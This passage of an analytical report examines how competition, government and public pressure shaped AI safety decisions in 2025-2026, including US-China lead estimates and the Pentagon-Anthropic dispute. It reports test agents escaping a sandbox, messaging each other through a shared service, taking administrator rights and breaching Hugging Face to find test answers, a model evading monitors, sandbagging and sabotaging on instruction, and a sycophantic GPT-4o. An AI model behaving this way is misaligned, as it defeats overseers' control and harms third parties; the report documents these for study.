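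If a danger takes two months to find, testing that starts a week before launch will not find it in time. Automation may speed up some of this work, but some tests are inherently slow. For example, to see what a determined criminal could get out of a model, testers may have to retrain it on specialised data. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models.

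Companies have also released models before publishing safety documents, or without publishing them at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. When a safety document is late or missing, outsiders can't examine the full test results before people begin using the model. This doesn't show that the company skipped the tests or was responding to a rival.

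### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The test, ExploitGym, checks whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards of its public products because it wanted to measure their full ability. They ran in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off, but could reach one shared service, Artifactory, to install software packages.

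OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

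On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI records that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

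By the following day, agents had found another way onto the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they collected exposed Hugging Face credentials, ran code on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face a day later and disclosed its role on 21 July.

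In June, on-call staff decided to let the run continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI already had a safety finding that could almost certainly have changed that decision, but failed to pass it on. The company blames weak escalation and gaps in its monitoring. It had systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

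None of these explanations involves a competitor or a launch date. The model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Haste may help explain why monitoring lagged behind training, but that is an inference, and the breach is much better evidence of poor internal communication than of competitive pressure.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's own posts show that it responded by stopping several kinds of work for different lengths of time, although press accounts often describe a single two-week pause. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

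| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | After the incident | Two weeks later |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | Case by case; a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August |
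| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Already on hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |

Two safety findings prompted these measures. One was the breach, and the other concerned Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its 1 September post,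 the company said it had paused training after the breach to secure its systems, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also linked the two.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI also acted alone. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down by itself. OpenAI's pause shows that a company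 can do so, at least briefly, while work on its products continues.

Pressure from employees may have worked against pressure from rivals. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

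OpenAI had paused work over safety on a smaller scale before, though Forlini calls this the first time it had paused parts of its AI development for that reason. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that the company had also paused a different unreleased model after it escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In both the Hugging Face and GitHub cases, OpenAI stopped after a model had already acted outside its limits. The halt to some of Astra's development is a better example of precaution because OpenAI acted on test results before that model had caused a known incident.

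### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical rating. By then it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

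The company had evidence for its judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, in which agents faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking decoy systems. Without its usual safeguards, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to extract forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

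OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its own chain of thought and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes complete sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI had spent much of August extending the use of those monitors. The company pointed out that Astra had evaded the monitors mainly when instructed to, and that in ordinary tests it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

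Safety findings affected when and how OpenAI released Astra, but it is harder to say whether any finding could have stopped the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in August, while parts of the work were on hold, the company was already saying it would eventually release the model. Neither OpenAI's *Path to Astra* nor its safety overview names a test result that would have kept Astra off the market.

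The role of competition is also uncertain. OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as trying to regain the initiative. The journalist's interpretation is plausible, but the release date doesn't confirm it.

On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist warned in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The warning is about training ever more capable models, and Pachocki considers Astra much better aligned than its predecessor, so he could consistently support its release and still want future training to slow down.

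A less quoted passage of Pachocki's essay is better evidence about pressure. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that he doesn't necessarily think greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the research community as a whole. A senior decision-maker is therefore giving his company's position in the race as the reason for a course he might not choose for everyone, which is close to the reasoning of a player in the prisoner's dilemma. The motive isn't purely commercial, because Pachocki also writes that OpenAI originally sought a place at the frontier to influence what advanced AI does to the world.

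Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is sound if the defensive systems arrive first and work as intended. But Pachocki doubts that alignment research will keep up, and he warns against using the need for defence as "an excuse for recklessness".

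Anthropic's actions in 2026 followed a similar sequence. In April it disclosed that its Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, and it restricted access to the model. In early June it called for a coordinated slowdown among leading developers. A few days later, The Next Web reports, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The guardrails are evidence that safety concerns changed the product, but the dates alone don't show that competition decided when it came out.

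### The dispute over unreleased models

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies should release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was solvable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

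Employees with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. This is good evidence of distrust inside the companies, but the employees were predicting what executives would do, not describing a decision they had made. A few people had spoken publicly before. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly shared Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone, and also said he believed the company was trying its best.

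OpenAI told Mills in response that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security. It also rejected internal use as a safe alternative, saying that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic on this point. Withholding a model stops the public from misusing it, but the prototype that led the breach had no public users. It caused the damage during an internal test, with fewer safeguards than a commercial product would have had. When OpenAI later recreated the conditions and added the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, attempts to compromise the company's infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer. An internal model can therefore be more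 dangerous than the same model on sale, unless the company protects its research systems at least as well as its products.

A company that withholds its strongest model from customers gives up some sales, but it can still compete by using the model to build the next one, and its rivals have the same reason to do so. Kahn reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every day of human work.

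## Pressure from governments, national rivalry and the public

A government could relieve competitive pressure on companies by making them all slow down together. In September 2026 the Trump administration refused to do this, arguing that China would not slow down. Governments can also press a single company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Voters and users press both companies and governments, sometimes towards haste and sometimes towards a ban. The evidence on China better supports the claim that the United States has room for a delay of some months than the claim that it has room for none.

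### The argument that the United States cannot slow down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios). He had made the same argument in June (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). President Trump's version of the argument was that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

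The argument needs four premises:

- The race is close enough for a delay to change who is ahead.
- China would carry on at full speed if the United States slowed down.
- A Chinese win would be worse than the accidents that a slowdown would prevent.
- Slowing down would in fact lose the lead.

Taken literally, "nothing else matters" goes further than any of these. If losing to China is as bad as the disaster itself, and any delay means losing, then the loss from delay, L, equals the harm of the disaster, C, and the stopping threshold, L / C, is 100%. Pressure would then settle the decision before anyone ran a test, because no realistic safety finding could justify a delay. Bessent probably did not mean it literally, since he was about to discuss shared risks with Chinese officials.

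### How close the race is

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models use different units and range from about 3% to about eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared the results with those DeepSeek had published. The Decoder reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are mostly Chinese. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) collects figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Stanford University and Chinese researchers.

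| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as interpreted by CAISI | The same | About 2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight and leading models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
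| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in China Daily | Chinese and US models, 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Stanford, in China Daily | Best Chinese and US models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | The same, after September 2026 | About 3% |

The percentages look so small partly because models of very different ability can get similar scores on easy tests. CAISI estimated each model's ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were more than 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easier task that DeepSeek's model solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed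 more than 99% of the time, a gap of less than 5 points.

CAISI's results show both patterns. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. DeepSeek scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on a set of difficult cybersecurity problems, and 44% to 78% on a private test of moving software between programming languages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap "has closed almost completely", but it also warns of growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are.

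The choice of tests matters as much. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its own report, whereas CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, but its method better protects against choosing tests that give a flattering result. The same disagreement arose again in July over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. For a decision about dangerous capabilities, the cybersecurity result is more informative than an average over school-style tests.

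The best-supported estimate of the US lead over China in 2026 is roughly four to eight months. It is less clear whether that lead is shrinking or growing. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports its June figure of 6%. But Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on the copying of US models took effect.

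All these estimates compare released models. The employees who spoke to Mills in November said that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful unreleased models, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much. A lead in unreleased models is also easier to lose, because a thief who copied the weights would eliminate it overnight.

### Whether China would hold back too

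China's public response to the September calls for a slowdown was discouraging. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warning against "confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) found no sign that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart.

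However, Guo was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei made China an unattractive offer. Amodei wanted China to join a global slowdown, but as Castillo and Chan report, he also called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A government might reject that offer and still accept one in which both sides made comparable concessions. Nobody has tested this, because Washington has not offered such a deal. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

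Chinese AI policy shows signs of both competition and caution. According to Just Security, US intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Brookings describes Chinese programmes as aimed at using AI in factories, hospitals and government services, which doesn't require China to build the most powerful model first. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment, though the assessors concentrate heavily on political content. This doesn't show that China is willing to slow down, but it does show that Chinese officials see risks of their own in the technology.

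The two governments have begun to talk about those risks. A week after ruling out a pause, Bessent said the United States was open to discussions (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He expected that by November the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

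In June Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to keep its lead, according to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a hostile Chinese report of the speech. If he is right, the United States can also use its lead to bargain, and the best time to seek an agreement is while the lead lasts. It is sensible to assume that "the Chinese won't pause" if the pause depends on trust, but this is a much weaker objection to an agreement that each side could check. Neither government has yet proposed such an agreement.

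### Whether losing would be worse than an accident

How bad a Chinese win would be depends partly on values. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI. An authoritarian state with the most capable systems could use them to watch its own citizens more closely and to threaten other countries. People who share this fear may still disagree about what "winning" means. In their remarks, neither Bessent nor Trump said when the race would end, and if it has no end, a rival that gets ahead for six months may not have won anything permanent.

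Even a very bad outcome does not settle the matter, because the decision depends on how much a slowdown changes its probability. Let W be the harm of a lasting Chinese lead, and C, as before, the harm of an AI disaster. A slowdown is worthwhile if

(fall in the chance of disaster) × C > (rise in the chance of a lasting Chinese lead) × W.

Suppose a disaster and a lasting Chinese lead are equally bad, at 100 units of harm each. If slowing down cuts the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 3, it prevents 5 units of expected harm and adds 3, so the United States should slow down. If it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 8 points instead, the United States should carry on. Even someone who considers a Chinese lead the worst possible outcome needs to estimate how much slowing down would raise its chance, and Bessent's argument doesn't include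 that estimate.

The two harms also overlap. An American system that escaped control would endanger Americans whether or not the United States was ahead of China, and a country that lost control of its most advanced AI would gain nothing useful from being ahead.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei accepts much of the argument from Chinese competition, but he concludes that democracies can still slow down without China, within limits. In the passage that Berkowitz quotes, he argues that they can slow down by no more than US companies' lead over authoritarian states. If they slow down by more, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

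If China continues at its usual speed, the longest delay the United States can accept without falling behind equals its lead. With an eight-month lead, US companies could work at half speed for 16 months. They would then reach each new level of capability eight months later than otherwise, at about the same time as their Chinese rivals. A four-month lead would allow eight months at half speed. A complete two-week stop, the same length as OpenAI's partial pause in August, would use up about 6% of an eight-month lead.

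The limit is a problem for Amodei's own plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels, and believes that alignment research in that time could greatly reduce the risk. On the estimates for 2026, a slowdown by democracies alone would gain four to eight months. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. Amodei supports chip restrictions to lengthen the lead, but they also make an agreement harder to reach, as the foreign ministry's reply suggests.

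The simple calculation may understate how much time a slowdown could gain, because Chinese companies' progress depends partly on that of American companies. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, a US research group that works on technology and national security, relays Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies collected at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP cautions that benchmarks can't separate the effect of copying from real Chinese engineering gains. If Chinese progress fell to 80% of its usual speed when American companies slowed to 50%, an eight-month lead would last about 27 months instead of 16, and the total delay would be about 13 months instead of eight.

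The United States also owes its lead to more than speed. It controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, compared with China's 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. The Hudson Institute, which credits export controls with widening the gap, says Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. A company that spends three more months testing a model keeps its chips and can use them to regain its lead if a rival draws level.

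A government has good reasons not to use its whole lead for a delay. Estimates of the lead differ by months, a theft could erase it, and if AI speeds up its own development, falling a month behind may become a bigger disadvantage than it is now. A cautious government might plan for a delay of two or three months and check its lead as it goes. Even that would be many times longer than the one week Anthropic took to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

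### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, with no exceptions set by the supplier. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday the 27th to agree.

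The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company from military supply chains and that Amodei described as reserved for US adversaries. Officials also raised the possibility of forcing the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and he called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

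On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The deadline also hurried OpenAI, which announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks that night. Sam Altman said the agreement also protected against domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. A few days later he conceded that OpenAI had rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and said the company was adding to its terms.

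Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked on 13 October for the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

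The government's case has some merit. Commanders need to know that a tool will work during an operation, and a supplier that can alter or restrict a model after delivery could leave them without it. Officials also objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do, because elected politicians and the courts are already responsible for that. The Pentagon said it saw no need for the exceptions because it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement.

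Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up with AI. An agency can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic also objected to weapons that select targets by themselves, because it judged that even the best current models were not reliable enough to do this safely. If the Pentagon disagreed, it could have switched to another supplier, as it did. Barring Anthropic from the supply chain was a much heavier penalty than the loss of one contract, and it showed every other AI company that it could be punished in the same way for refusing.

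The company accepted the penalty, so pressure did not dominate its decision about these two uses. It also gained something from refusing, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Its relations with the administration later improved, which Curi and Caputo credit partly to Bessent. The case also bears on the China argument. Many people prefer an American lead because they expect a democracy to limit what the state does with AI, but here the state punished a company for setting such limits.

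### How users brought back GPT-4o

Public pressure can make a company reverse a decision within days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described its removal as the loss of a friend. Within about a day, Altman announced that paying customers could have it back.

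OpenAI already had reason to be careful with GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and it presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic. Later in August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

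The users had a fair complaint, because suddenly withdrawing a product can hurt people who depend on it, and longer notice would have prevented much of the trouble. But a decision made in a day could hardly have drawn on new evidence about who was at risk from the model. The many people who loved GPT-4o were easy to hear, while those it might be harming were less likely to complain, or even to notice. The choice was reversible, which limits what we can learn from it about pivotal decisions, but the same imbalance could arise with a more dangerous model that millions of people had come to rely on.

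### Alarm before the midterm elections

Many Americans were uneasy about AI well before the incidents of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The same year, Gallup and SCSP found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. These answers show a general preference, but respondents gave up nothing by favouring safety, and few voters had yet chosen a candidate based on the issue.

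Street protests remained small. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and other protesters did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company stopped its work. A year later, the heads of the leading US developers publicly backed a slower pace. Shortly before that, OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face and the companies' own researchers had issued warnings. These events are likelier causes than the protests.

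On 13 September, 51 days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz reported that legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. Berkowitz also suggested that the companies were endorsing restraint to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not control. David Sacks, a former Trump official, called on the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeals for restraint were a bid to capture the regulators or an "election-season psyop". Alex Bores, a New York legislator on the opposite side of the debate, also cast doubt on the companies' sincerity. He pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported.

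Donors were also funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. A politician who responded to "public pressure" on AI that autumn was therefore also responding to AI companies and their investors.

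The administration made some concessions. At the end of September it signed a voluntary accord with leading companies, and in early October Bessent criticised "alarmism" but agreed that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). The timing suggests that public alarm contributed, although the summit with China and the companies' own appeals came in the same weeks.

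Voters had their most direct say on data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced restrictions at a record pace after years of offering tax breaks. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures CNBC counted in ten states, Political Wire reported. The main complaints were utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B.

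These are sound reasons for a town to refuse a building, but they have little to do with whether an AI system is safe. A limit on data centres applies equally to a company that tests its models for months and one that tests them for days. It may slow the whole industry a little, or only move construction to another state or country. If it leaves developers short of computing power, they may cut safety work before they cut training.

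In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. By September, Berkowitz reports, Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Under a binding rule, unlike a voluntary promise, a company could stop without losing ground to its American rivals. The rule would not bind China, so the limit that Amodei describes would still apply.

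Such a law would also have to define "the most advanced AI". If Congress defined it by the computing power used in training, the law could miss a smaller model that became dangerous through later training or access to new tools. If Congress defined it by what a model can do, someone would have to develop the tests, which takes longer than the seven weeks that were left before the election. A hurried bill could easily forbid harmless research, or leave out internal models such as the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

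### When public alarm improves a decision

The stopping rule can include public pressure. Let P be what a decision-maker expects to lose in votes, customers or reputation by going ahead. The decision-maker then stops if

r × C + P > L, or equivalently r > (L − P) / C.

With C = 100 and L = 15, the threshold is 15% when the public is indifferent. If going ahead carries a political penalty of 10, the threshold falls to 5%. If the penalty exceeds 15, the threshold falls below zero, and the decision-maker stops even if the system is perfectly safe. Pressure can therefore dominate decisions to halt as well as decisions to launch.

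Alarm is most likely to help where decision-makers have been ignoring harm to other people. If a company counts only its own losses from a disaster, a rise in P can bring its threshold closer to where it would be if the company counted everyone's losses. But public anger is a crude correction, because P depends on how vivid a danger is, not how probable. If two models carry the same risk but only one has been in the news, that model's developer may give up a useful product while the other model goes on sale with hardly any scrutiny.

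A demand for information is less likely to do damage than a demand for a particular outcome. If voters press for outside audits or prompt incident reports, politicians can act quickly without first knowing how large the danger is, and the results will help them decide what to do next. A temporary halt is also fairly safe to adopt in a hurry if it has an end date or a stated test for lifting it. A permanent ban, or a promise never to pause, needs much better evidence, because an official who has campaigned on either will find it hard to change course when new test results arrive.

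## How organisations keep going and judgement narrows under pressure

Executives can find it as hard as politicians do to change course, for instance after promising investors a product. Institutional inertia is the tendency of an organisation to continue a course because of its plans, commitments and routines. It makes the losses from stopping look larger and can lead people to underestimate the risk. The best-known experiment on the subject has replicated poorly, so the psychology deserves less confidence than it usually gets. Records of past decisions are more informative, and show that a warning can fail because it never reaches the person in charge, or because that person demands proof of danger instead of proof of safety.

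### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for starting it. The psychologist Barry Staw ran the classic test of this idea in 1976. He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, and the others learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told some students that, after five years in the scenario, the chosen division had recovered while the other had declined, and told the rest the opposite. Finally, everyone divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

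*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first investment choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) after bad results, but only 46.0% (about $9 million) after good results. The gap was smaller among students who had not made that choice. The usual interpretation is that people keep investing to prove that they were right.

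Armstrong and colleagues doubt that the students made a mistake. Nobody had told the students which division would earn more from the next dollar, so they could justify either choice. The effect disappeared when Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with Staw's materials and 365 students, but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. On average across the seven, students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones.

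A closer replication also failed. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, gave Staw's original story to 365 Polish speakers. Participants put more money into the successful division, and it made no measurable difference who had made the first choice (p = 0.83). But Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their choice in writing, and the Polish team omitted this step. If people become committed by defending a decision, as executives do before a board, the replication could have missed the effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and one mixed result.

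Studies of working organisations offer suggestive evidence at best. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. The old managers may have been protecting their own decisions, but new managers also gain by blaming losses on their predecessors. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested a remedy, giving later decisions to someone who did not make the first one, and found support for it only under some conditions.

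Continuing can also make sense to an unbiased decision-maker. Suppose training a model costs 100 and the finished model will earn 120. Before training starts, going ahead is worth 20, so an expected harm of 50 is a good reason not to start. Once the company has spent 90, it needs to spend only 10 more to earn the 120. Going ahead is then worth 110, so the same expected harm no longer justifies stopping. The later testers find a danger, the larger it has to be to change the decision, which is a good reason to test before most of the money is spent.

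### Threat and haste

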